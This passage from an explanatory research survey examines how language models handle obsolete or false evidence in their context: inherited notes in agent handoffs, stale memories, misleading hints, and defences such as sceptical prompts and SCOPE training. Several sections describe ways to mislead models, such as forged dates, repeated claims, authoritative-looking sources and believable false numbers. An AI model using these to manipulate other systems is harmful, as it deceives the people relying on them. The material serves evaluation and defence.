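The tasks are also easier for larger models, which could be the only reason they resist obsolete notes. Hu and Ramachandran tested this by making the counting task harder until a larger model scored about the same from a fresh start as a smaller one. Where both scored about 86%, full inheritance lowered the 1.7B model's score by 9 points and raised the 4B model's by 14. Where both scored about 70%, it lowered the 1.7B model's score by 12 points and raised the 8B model's by 27. The reuse benefit was nearly equal within each pair, so the difference came from the stale penalty. The larger models therefore resisted obsolete notes better even when the task was just as hard for them.

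This resistance disappeared when the researchers removed the correct note. Given only the raw evidence and 32 copies of the obsolete conclusion, the four models from 0.6B to 8B chose the obsolete answer 69%, 97%, 90% and 94% of the time. The 8B model's accuracy fell from 84% to 6%, although it could still have worked out the answer from the evidence.

When the larger models had both notes, they evidently used them rather than recalculating. With full inheritance, the 8B model scored about 98%, compared with 85% from a fresh start, so it must have been using the correct note. Hu and Ramachandran conclude that the larger models compare the two notes. A sub-agent whose parent never corrected its conclusion has no second note to compare, and in this test being larger did not protect it.

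The net harm is also limited to certain tasks. At the default difficulty, the 1.7B model lost 38 points on the sums and nothing on the counting task. The researchers also adapted questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, MuSiQue, and found no significant net harm for any model. HotpotQA's answers appear in the supplied paragraphs, so a note saves little work, and the smaller models scored too low on MuSiQue to lose much. Larger models again tended to choose the obsolete answer less often.

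### Notes written by a parent model

A real context would rarely contain 32 identical copies of an experimenter-written sentence, so Hu and Ramachandran ran a live handoff in which a parent and a sub-agent used the same model. The parent wrote a note with running totals for an incomplete list of purchases, then wrote a corrected note after receiving the missing purchase. The sub-agent inherited both notes, again with the outdated one repeated.

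The 1.7B model lost 17 points with one copy of the outdated note and 43 with 32 copies. None of the other three models changed significantly. Some of the loss came from the parent's poor performance, because the 1.7B parent derived the outdated conclusion and then corrected it in only half the cases. In those cases, the 1.7B sub-agent lost 26 points, while the 4B and 8B sub-agents gained 13 and 14 points in the corresponding cases. A brief handoff note that did not restate the totals had no net effect on any model, so part of the harm may come from how authoritative the old note looks.

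A replication with three Llama models supports a simpler pattern than a danger band. On the counting task, Llama-3.1-8B resisted the obsolete notes at every level of difficulty, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 3 points at the easiest level, where it scored 60% from a fresh start. The 1B model also lost accuracy at several levels, but its losses are weak evidence. Its fresh-start scores never exceeded 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing in the main benchmark. On a harder version of the sums, even the 8B model lost 14 points. A model that resists obsolete notes on one task may follow them on another where checking takes more work.

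### What a curated handoff should contain

A curated handoff works better than full inheritance because it keeps the useful conclusion and leaves out the obsolete one. Averaged over the four models up to 8B, accuracy was 95% with a curated handoff, 74% with full inheritance and 72% from a fresh start. The advantage over full inheritance was 50 points for the 1.7B model but only 2 or 3 points for the 4B and 8B models. Curation also improved results by an average of 10 points on MuSiQue and 7 points on HotpotQA.

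A simpler policy is to give weak models a fresh start and let strong ones inherit everything. With a threshold chosen on the synthetic tasks, this policy raised accuracy on those tasks by 5 points compared with letting every model inherit everything, but lowered it by 5 points on MuSiQue. A model's fresh-start accuracy doesn't determine whether its inherited notes will help more than they hurt.

The 95% is an upper bound because the experimenters knew which conclusion was correct. A real curator could pass on the obsolete one by mistake, leaving the sub-agent with no correct note. If this did as much damage as the 32 copies did on their own, the 8B model would score about 100% when given the correct conclusion and 6% when given the obsolete one. To match full inheritance, the curator would have to be right about 98% of the time for the 8B model, but only about half the time for the 1.7B model.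 Curation is therefore riskier for a model that can already compare conflicting notes.

A handoff can reduce this risk by including information the successor can check. In an example from *Handoff Debt* (2026), which studies coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, the software records which files changed, the last test command and its result, and keeps these separate from the previous agent's interpretation and advice. The successor can rerun the test before relying on the advice.

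Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested what happens when agents pass on notes that each draw on the one before. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, played 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight times and kept its whole history, or eight agents played once each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. Every model played well when given a note of that length stating the rules.

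Every model did worse in the chain than with its own history. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.57 over the last four games with its own history, 4.12 in the chain and 2.21 with no information. With notes, Astra thus lost 19% of what it gained from its history, and the other five models lost 26–48%. Most of the loss came from rules missing from the notes. Astra's later notes misstated only 4% of the facts, but when one note contained a false statement, the next repeated it 49% of the time and corrected it 20% of the time.

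Liu then let each writer read the record of all earlier games before writing the 300 characters. On the ten games where each model had lost the most, this recovered 82% of Astra's loss and 70% of GPT-6.1 Sol's, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Giving the next agent the entire record worked even better. Hu and Ramachandran found that a curated note beats full inheritance, but their full context repeated an obsolete conclusion, whereas Liu's record contained screens and actions without any agent's reasoning. Both results are consistent with passing on observations freely while being selective about conclusions.

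### Does size help against other bad evidence?

Larger models are less affected by a false statement that contradicts what they learned in training. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) put sentences such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital and measured how much this raised the model's logit for "Munich", the score that the model converts into a probability. The average increase for false statements fell from 9.69 in a model with 111 million parameters to 2.30 in one with 13 billion. An increase of 9.69 multiplies a word's odds against a word whose logit is unchanged by about 16,000, compared with about 10 for an increase of 2.30.

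Across the seven Cerebras-GPT models in the main experiment, the increase followed a power law, E(N) = aN^b, where N is the number of parameters and b is −0.33. Ten times as many parameters therefore roughly halved the effect. For a random word such as "Calculator", the increase instead grew with model size, from 0.82 to 1.97. Pythia, another family of models, showed the same two trends. All these models date from 2023, and none exceeds 13 billion parameters. The false statements also contradicted public facts, which larger models are more likely to have learned. Larger models would not have this advantage with a private fact, such as which room a meeting is in.

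Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested four Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 8B, on private facts of this kind. A prompt might contain a calendar entry for Room B and a stored memory of Room A. When the prompt plainly presented the memory as an old note, the smallest model followed it 19% of the time and the others almost never did. They then made the memory look more trustworthy, for example by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. At the strongest setting, the models followed the memory 63%, 72%, 93% and 100% of the time, from smallest to largest.

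The later date affected the larger models most. Averaged over the other features of the note, it raised the rate of following the memory by 15–26 points in the two smaller models and 52–56 points in the two larger ones. A one-day difference was enough to produce an effect, and the larger models were better at reading the dates.

It is debatable whether this is a failure of judgement. Preferring the later of two dated records is usually sensible, and the successful repairs in *StaleBench* worked that way, but here the date was false. Marking the calendar entry as authoritative made the 4B and 8B models follow the memory 42 and 33 points less often, but hardly changed the two smaller models. The larger models made more use of cues about reliability, which helped when the cues were true and hurt when they were false.

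Model size had little effect in other tests, explaining only 6% of the variation in Chattaraj and Raj's scores for retrieving the latest value. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), the ordinary benchmark scores of 15 open reasoning models also did not predict how well the models recovered from another model's wrong steps.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning lets a model check conclusions it has inherited, but the model may also elaborate on a mistake. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to verify it, and asked for a new solution. The table shows accuracy averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

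| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | −3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | −14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | −33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | −16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 27% | −15 |

When given a wrong draft, the larger GPT-OSS model lost much less accuracy than the smaller one, but the two Qwen3 models lost about the same amount. GPT-5 lost little, though each set had only 10 to 21 problems. The wrong drafts also came from weaker open models, so the errors in them may have been easy for GPT-5 to spot. Telling the open models that the draft was wrong did not generally restore their accuracy. On a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, their new solutions still resembled the wrong draft more than solutions written without it did.

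Comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off give mixed results. On a subset of 40 scenarios from the delegation tasks, Qwen3-1.7B lost 17 points from full inheritance with reasoning and 15 without it. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave two models science questions with short background passages, some of them false. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Reasoning | No passages | Two misleading passages |
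|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 96.2 | 77.0 |
| Hunyuan-7B | Off | 70.1 | 63.6 |
| Hunyuan-7B | On | 83.1 | 62.5 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the harm from misinformation. Both models lost more accuracy with reasoning on, but they also started from a higher accuracy. When both passages were misleading, Qwen3-8B was still more accurate with reasoning than without it, and Hunyuan-7B was only about a point worse. These results support the weaker conclusion that the misleading passages cancelled most or all of the benefit of reasoning.

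Other evidence clearly favours reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes in the context, and that larger models without reasoning have the same problem. With reasoning on, Qwen3 models were no less accurate when every earlier answer in the context was wrong.

Reasoning cannot help if the model has no grounds for doubt. In part of *The Memory Trust Gap*, the prompt contained an outdated memory and no current value. Qwen3-8B followed the memory every time, with or without reasoning, but it could not have worked out the right answer from the prompt. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) provides a fairer test, because it used sources with impossible statistics, which the models could in principle have detected. These sources influenced Claude and Qwen models about as much as sources with valid statistics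 did, and switching reasoning on didn't make the models detect the impossible numbers.

Training may matter as much as the amount of reasoning. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* reports that reinforcement learning improved recovery from wrong steps after training on worked solutions had stopped helping. But the key-and-lock experiments showed that reinforcement learning can teach a model to switch only if the model already tries the alternative sometimes.

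### Inherited errors in frontier models

The experiments that isolate the effect of an obsolete conclusion cover small models, up to 14B parameters in the delegation study and 8B in *The Memory Trust Gap*. The comparisons with reasoning on and off also rely mainly on small open models. Liu's experiment includes GPT-6 Astra, but it measures what information is lost in notes and doesn't insert an obsolete conclusion.

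The broadest evidence on models from 2026 concerns inherited code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten coding agents work through chains of 20 requests on real software projects. Each request began in a new conversation, with the code as the previous request had left it. Hidden tests checked the work after every request, but the agents never saw the results. If the work failed, the next request started from faulty code, and the agent had no warning.

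Claude Opus 5.5 left the code passing all tests at the end of 67% of chains of requests, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra and 39% for Claude Opus 4.8. Even Opus 5.5, the strongest model, failed more often as failures accumulated, from 3.5% of requests when no earlier request had failed to 6.4% after one failure and 21.9% after three or more. Some of this increase occurs because difficult projects produce more failures at every stage, but agents also failed the same request 9 to 19 percentage points more often on broken code than on the developers' own code.

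When all the earlier work had passed its tests, Opus 5.5 completed 95.9% of requests on agent-written code and 96.5% on human-written code, so agent authorship itself was not the problem. An agent can ignore an obsolete note, but it may have to repair faulty code before its own changes will work, so the higher failure rate on faulty code reflects both misplaced trust and extra work.

Having the agents review their work more carefully would not necessarily solve this. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished implementation was correct, they were right only 53% of the time. Telling an agent that its work had failed and allowing one repair attempt before the next request helped somewhat more, raising the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

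## Resisting false evidence while still accepting true updates

Most of the tests so far measure how often false or outdated evidence misleads a model. A model that ignored its context would get a perfect score on them, but it would also keep recommending `scipy.histogram` after reading that the function no longer exists. To distinguish this model from one that weighs evidence well, a test also has to include evidence that the model should believe.

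### Two rates instead of one

A two-sided test measures an update rate u, the share of true updates that the model accepts, and a resistance r, the share of false ones that it rejects. A simple way to combine them is

score = u + r − 1.

A model that always obeys its context has u = 1 and r = 0, so it scores 0. A model that always ignores its context has u = 0 and r = 1, and it scores 0 too. So does a model that accepts 30% of all updates at random, since its rates are 0.3 and 0.7. A model that makes no mistakes scores 1, and a negative score means that the model accepts false updates more often than true ones. (Medical statisticians rate diagnostic tests with the same formula, which they call Youden's index.)

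Suppose model A has u = 0.95 and r = 0.40, and model B has u = 0.70 and r = 0.75. B would rank far ahead of A on a test of resistance alone, but behind it on a test of updating alone. A's combined score is 0.35 and B's is 0.45, so B is slightly better overall.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

The combined score gives both rates equal weight. That suits a setting where true and false updates are equally common and the two mistakes are equally costly. In general, if a share p of updates is true, the average cost per update is

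cost = p(1 − u)c₁ + (1 − p)(1 − r)c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of rejecting a true update and c₂ the cost of accepting a false one. The table shows what happens over 100 updates if 90 of them are true.

| Policy | True updates rejected | False updates accepted | Total cost if both mistakes cost 1 | Total cost if accepting a falsehood costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 64.5 |
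| Model B | 27 | 2.5 | 29.5 | 52 |
| Always obey | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Always ignore | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

When the two mistakes are equally harmful, accepting everything in the context is narrowly the best policy, even though its score is zero. Model B is better than model A once accepting a falsehood does more than about 6.4 times as much harm as rejecting a true update. Developers can therefore favour A for an assistant that looks up cinema times, but should favour B for one that pays invoices to account numbers it finds in emails. Researchers can't know how much harm each mistake would do to every user, so they should publish both rates and not just a combined score.

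### How tests came to measure both

Early experiments tested whether models would abandon what they had learned in training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same type and found that models tended to keep their original answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the edited passages were unconvincing. In their example, the passage says that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C."

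Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write passages supporting an answer that differed from the tested model's original answer. When GPT-4 received two of these passages and none supporting its original answer, it kept that answer only 9% of the time on questions about people, works and places, and ChatGPT only 4%. When one passage supported the model's answer and one contradicted it, GPT-4 kept its answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT 43%. Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias. That fits GPT-4, but ChatGPT chose the contradicting passage's answer more often than not until it had two passages on each side.

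These percentages don't measure whether the models were right to keep their answers. GPT-4's answers from memory were wrong for 49% of the questions, and the researchers kept those questions in the test, so a model that kept its answer could have been rejecting false evidence or repeating its own mistake.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) separated the two cases in *ClashEval*. They asked six models more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, sports records, news and other subjects, and supplied a document with either the right answer or an altered one. In the table, u covers questions where only the document was right, and r covers questions where only the model's own answer was right. Rates are percentages and scores are in percentage points.

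| Model | u | r | u + r − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1 | 58.5 | 48.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 43.6 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0 | 38.8 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 32.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1 | 23.7 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3 | 79.3 | 20.8 | 0.1 |

The models differed much more in resistance than in updating. Llama-3 scored almost zero on resistance, but 26% of its answers in the resistance group matched neither the document nor the model's prior. If resistance only meant not repeating the false value, those answers would count and Llama-3's score would be 26, higher than GPT-3.5's.

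*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) applied two-sided scoring to ten later or smaller models, using user messages instead of documents. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, and a user message then proposed a wrong option if the answer was right, or the correct option if it was wrong.

| Model | u | r | u + r − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 91.7 | 71.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.2 | 80.6 | 62.8 |
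| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 95.3 | 54.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8 | 52.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.5 | 75.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.4 | 90.1 | 33.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.6 | 96.1 | 27.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.6 | 37.8 | 13.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 35.8 | 50.1 | −14.1 |

GPT-4o mini was the best at resisting false evidence, but it accepted less than a third of the corrections and ranks seventh overall. SmolLM3-3B adopted every option the user proposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku have similar scores for opposite reasons, since one rarely gave up a right answer and the other almost always accepted a correction.

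The ranking is less precise than the decimals imply. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 95% of the questions correctly at first, so its update rate is based on only about 78 of its 1,665 trials, and those probably involve the questions that were hardest for it. The three smallest models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma3-4B) also ran under a separate protocol that forced them to answer with a single letter.

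### Why a learner needs a signal

In *Wavering Oracles*, the true and false suggestions had the same form, so a model could only tell them apart by its own knowledge of the subject. Without that knowledge, no model could have scored above zero on average. If true and false updates look alike to a learner, it must accept both with the same probability a. It then accepts true updates at rate u = a and resists false ones at rate r = 1 − a, so its score, u + r − 1, is zero. For such a learner, more training or longer reasoning could change a but not the score.

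To do better, the learner needs a signal, a feature that is more common among true updates than false ones. Suppose 90% of true updates and 20% of false ones carry a mark of approval. A learner that accepts only marked updates has u = 0.9 and r = 0.8, for a score of 0.7. The signal's value depends on how hard it is to forge. If an attacker copies the mark onto every false update, r drops to 0 and the score to −0.1, which is worse than accepting every update.

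A learner can sometimes obtain a signal by gathering more evidence. In the key-and-lock game that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built, for example, repeated failures indicated that the lock had changed. But in Nik Khah's button game, more of the same evidence could not help, and the learner needed a verified reward.

### Dates, sources, agreement and plausibility

Dates are the most direct signal that evidence is obsolete, and they worked well in *StaleBench*. However, whoever writes a document can give it a false date, and a false date made Hu and Ramachandran's larger models much more likely to rely on a wrong memory. Accurate dates can also mislead. Two later edits to pyflow's instruction file updated the file's date, which made its outdated test command look more recent than it was.

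A source's reputation can help a model choose between conflicting claims when their dates don't. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. They attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much each attribution changed the probability of the model's answers. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government offices and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. All 13 tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The study can't show whether these preferences make a model more accurate, because the facts were invented and neither table was true.

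A source's name is also just text in the prompt, unless the retrieval software supplies it from a record that the document's author can't edit. Some models react strongly to an unsupported appeal to authority. In Nee and colleagues' experiments, Gemma3-4B abandoned correct answers 36.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed that an expert or textbook disagreed than when the user merely expressed doubt. The claim made almost no difference to Qwen3-4B. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026), a study of 40 open models, also reports credulity toward trusted speakers and warns that an attacker could build up trust and then introduce falsehoods.

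Agreement between sources is informative only if they make their mistakes independently. A rough formula for the number of independent sources that n partly dependent ones are worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five pages that copy the same article have ρ = 1 and count as one. Nee and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.285 among the first answers of seven models, which makes the seven worth about 2.6 independent ones. Taking the most common answer was right 88.6% of the time, less often than the best single model (95.3%). Weighting each model by its record on other questions raised this to 96.2%.

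The models in *Whose Facts Win?* responded more to repeated text than to additional sources. When the same social media account's table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to a government table that appeared once. When the researchers instead named two accounts above a single copy of the table, the models still preferred the government table. Repeating the table shifted the answers by 30 points on average, while naming a second account shifted them by only 6. An attacker could therefore gain more by repeating a claim than by attributing it to a second source.

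The last signal is whether a claim fits what the model already knows. In ClashEval, the further an altered value was from a model's own answer, the less likely the model was to adopt it. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, although the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 mg and rejected those that gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Plausibility thus filtered out the extreme errors but not a 50% overdose, so an attacker could mislead the model by choosing a believable number.

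A model's confidence in its prior helps a little more. Wu and colleagues found that for every 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, it followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. But a model can be very sure of a fact that changed last week, so its confidence is least useful when its answer is out of date.

### Sceptical instructions and training

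Memory repair and curated handoffs are meant to remove bad evidence before it reaches the model. Reader-side defences instead change how the model handles the context it receives. The simplest is to instruct the model to be sceptical. Another, which takes more resources, is to train it on a mixture of true and false contexts.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compared several such defences on MIST, a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Each question appears in four versions: with no hint, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint in the same style, and with irrelevant text. Of the questions each model answered correctly without a hint, GPT-5.5 still answered 89.5% correctly with a misleading one, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 75.4%. Without hints, the two Claude models scored within half a point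 of each other, so ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

The researchers tested the defences on two small models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on good responses. Preference training shows the model a better and a worse response to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. One version of preference training used only prompts with misleading hints, while the researchers' method, SCOPE, used all four kinds of prompt equally.

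| Model and defence | r | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, correct hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no defence | 65.0 | 94.5 | 98.1 |
| Warning in the prompt | 81.7 | 92.8 | 96.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.6 | 93.4 | 96.7 |
| Preference training, misleading hints only | 80.9 | 91.7 | 95.4 |
| SCOPE | 83.7 | 95.0 | 98.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no defence | 68.5 | 69.5 | 78.5 |
| Warning in the prompt | 78.4 | 69.0 | 77.2 |
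| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.6 | 67.5 | 73.5 |
| Preference training, misleading hints only | 76.7 | 70.9 | 56.4 |
| SCOPE | 79.4 | 72.0 | 80.0 |

Training Llama-3.2-3B only on misleading hints made it reject hints in general. Its accuracy was then 70.9% without hints and 56.4% with correct hints. A test of only its resistance to misleading hints would have shown an 8-point improvement.

The other defences differed less from one another. A warning provided most of the added resistance in both models and lowered accuracy with correct hints by less than 2 points. SCOPE avoided that loss. Sun and colleagues say that SCOPE roughly halves the rate at which misleading hints overturn correct answers. That is true for Qwen3-4B (from 35.0% to 16.3%), but the rate fell by only about a third for Llama-3.2-3B (from 31.5% to 20.6%).

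Accuracy with a correct hint includes questions the models could already answer, but the gain over accuracy with no hint gives a lower limit on the update rate. Without a defence, Qwen3-4B got 5.5% of the questions wrong with no hint, and correct hints raised its accuracy by 3.6 points, so it accepted at least 65% of the corrections it needed. After SCOPE, the lower limit is 62%. For Llama-3.2-3B, it is 30% before SCOPE and 29% after. The true rates could be higher, but these figures don't suggest that SCOPE made either model better at accepting corrections.

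This may be because the researchers chose training questions that the model answered correctly by itself but wrongly with a misleading hint. Such questions teach a model to defend a correct answer, but not to give up a wrong one. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) warns of a related danger, that someone could misuse training that stabilizes a model's beliefs across contexts to protect errors from correction.

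Instructions have been less effective against repetition. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This reduced the effect of repeated tables, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preferences. They then trained Gemma-3-4B to respond to a repeated table as it had responded to a single copy. Combined with an instruction about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79% when a government source faced an unattributed table, and kept 73% of the original preference for the government. The training preserves the model's existing preferences, so it can't correct a model that favors the wrong sources.

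How much scepticism hurts performance also depends on the task. A model that rejects a hint can often still answer a multiple-choice question, but the agents in Zhan and colleagues' study completed far fewer ordinary tasks when told to scrutinise their tools' output.

### Answering from each source separately

Another defence has the model answer from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers. A planted page can then change only one of those answers, whereas in a shared prompt it could affect how the model processes the other documents. Wu and colleagues attribute a version of this defence to Xiang and colleagues (2024).

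Suppose the program takes a majority vote over five pages. If each page is independently wrong 20% of the time, and the wrong pages agree on the same value, the vote is wrong about 6% of the time. If all five copy the same source, it is wrong 20% of the time. More importantly, when only one of the five pages carries an update, the vote rejects it whether it is true or false, so u = 0, r = 1 and the score is zero. The defence is weakest just after a fact has changed, when most pages still give the old value. The program would need dates or some other signal to identify when a minority is right.

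Adding documents to a shared prompt has mixed effects. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the original one, GPT-4o's resistance rose from 36% to 54% and its update rate fell from 90% to 87%. Claude Opus's resistance rose only from 61% to 62%, while its update rate fell from 90% to 78%. GPT-4o's combined score rose by about 15 points, and Claude Opus's fell by about 11.

### Uncertainty thresholds

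A system could also reject or double-check an answer whenever the model is uncertain. This works only if misleading contexts make models less certain, and *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2025) found that such contexts often don't.

The longer version of the study, *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), took 3,000 questions from two standard datasets and used GPT-4.1 mini to write misleading passages for them. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times with no passage, with a correct one and with a misleading one. The analysis of misleading passages focuses on questions that a model usually answered correctly without a passage and usually answered wrongly with a misleading one. On these questions, the misleading passages made uncertainty scores more tightly concentrated at low values, so uncertainty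 was not a good warning of the errors. Correct passages also lowered uncertainty, so a low score could follow either good or bad evidence. A system that accepted every confident answer would have a high u and a low r.

The prompt may have caused part of this because it instructed the models to answer only from the supplied sources. A model could therefore be rightly confident about what a passage contained without being confident that the passage was true. The uncertainty measure also has a weakness because it uses a model's raw scores for possible next words, and adding the same amount to every score lowers the measured uncertainty without changing any word's probability. A fourth model, gpt-oss-20B, showed relatively stable uncertainty with misleading passages, so the problem varies between models.

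Zhou and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer was correct. The classifiers usually did better than the uncertainty scores. But the comparison covers answers given without added context, so it doesn't show that the classifiers would catch an answer based on a false document.

Comparing a model's confidence with and without a document works better than applying a fixed threshold to one answer. Wu and colleagues had models answer each question both ways and kept the answer with the higher confidence. Because the two sets of probabilities were distributed very differently, they ranked each answer's confidence among answers produced the same way. With this method, GPT-4o followed 21% of false documents, down from 61%, but rejected 17% of true documents in favour of its own answer, up from 4%. Its combined score rose from 23 to 51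 points. Llama-3's score rose from 0 to 30, but it rejected 38% of true documents, up from 4%. A user who mainly needs current information might reasonably decline this trade-off.

### What a high score leaves open

A high resistance score may only mean that the attack was weak. In Xie and colleagues' study, models tended to keep their original answers when a passage had one name swapped, but to accept the false claim when the passage was well written. MIST averages over nine kinds of misleading hint, but models were especially susceptible to authoritative-looking ones such as answer keys and lecture notes, which an attacker would naturally choose. An attacker can also keep trying. If a model resists 90% of false hints and each attempt is independent, it will withstand ten attempts only 35% of the time. As with the adversarially trained models, resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence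 of resistance to another.

The results depend as much on the choice of facts as on the choice of attack. Schuster and colleagues used invented people and places, so their results don't show how a model's existing knowledge affects its answers. In MIST, a model can do well by solving each problem itself, because the annotators excluded questions whose answers change over time. That ability wouldn't help it judge whether a colleague really has a new telephone number. Both MIST and ClashEval contain far more errors than ordinary documents, so the rates they report don't estimate how often users will receive a wrong answer.

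Errors in an answer key can distort either rate. One of ClashEval's published examples gives the Olympic record for the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require an average speed of more than 700 kilometres an hour. A model that rejected this value would lose marks for failing to update.

The hardest problem is that relying on a prior can look like good or bad handling of evidence, depending on which side of the conflict the prior supports. In FactConsolidation, the obsolete values are often true in the real world, so a model that trusts its prior appears unable to accept updates. In MIST, the misleading hints contradict answers that the model can often work out, so the same habit looks like resistance to false evidence. A better test would include both true and false updates, with some of each agreeing with the model's prior and some contradicting it. If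 u and r change sharply depending on which side the prior supports, the test mostly measures the model's prior.
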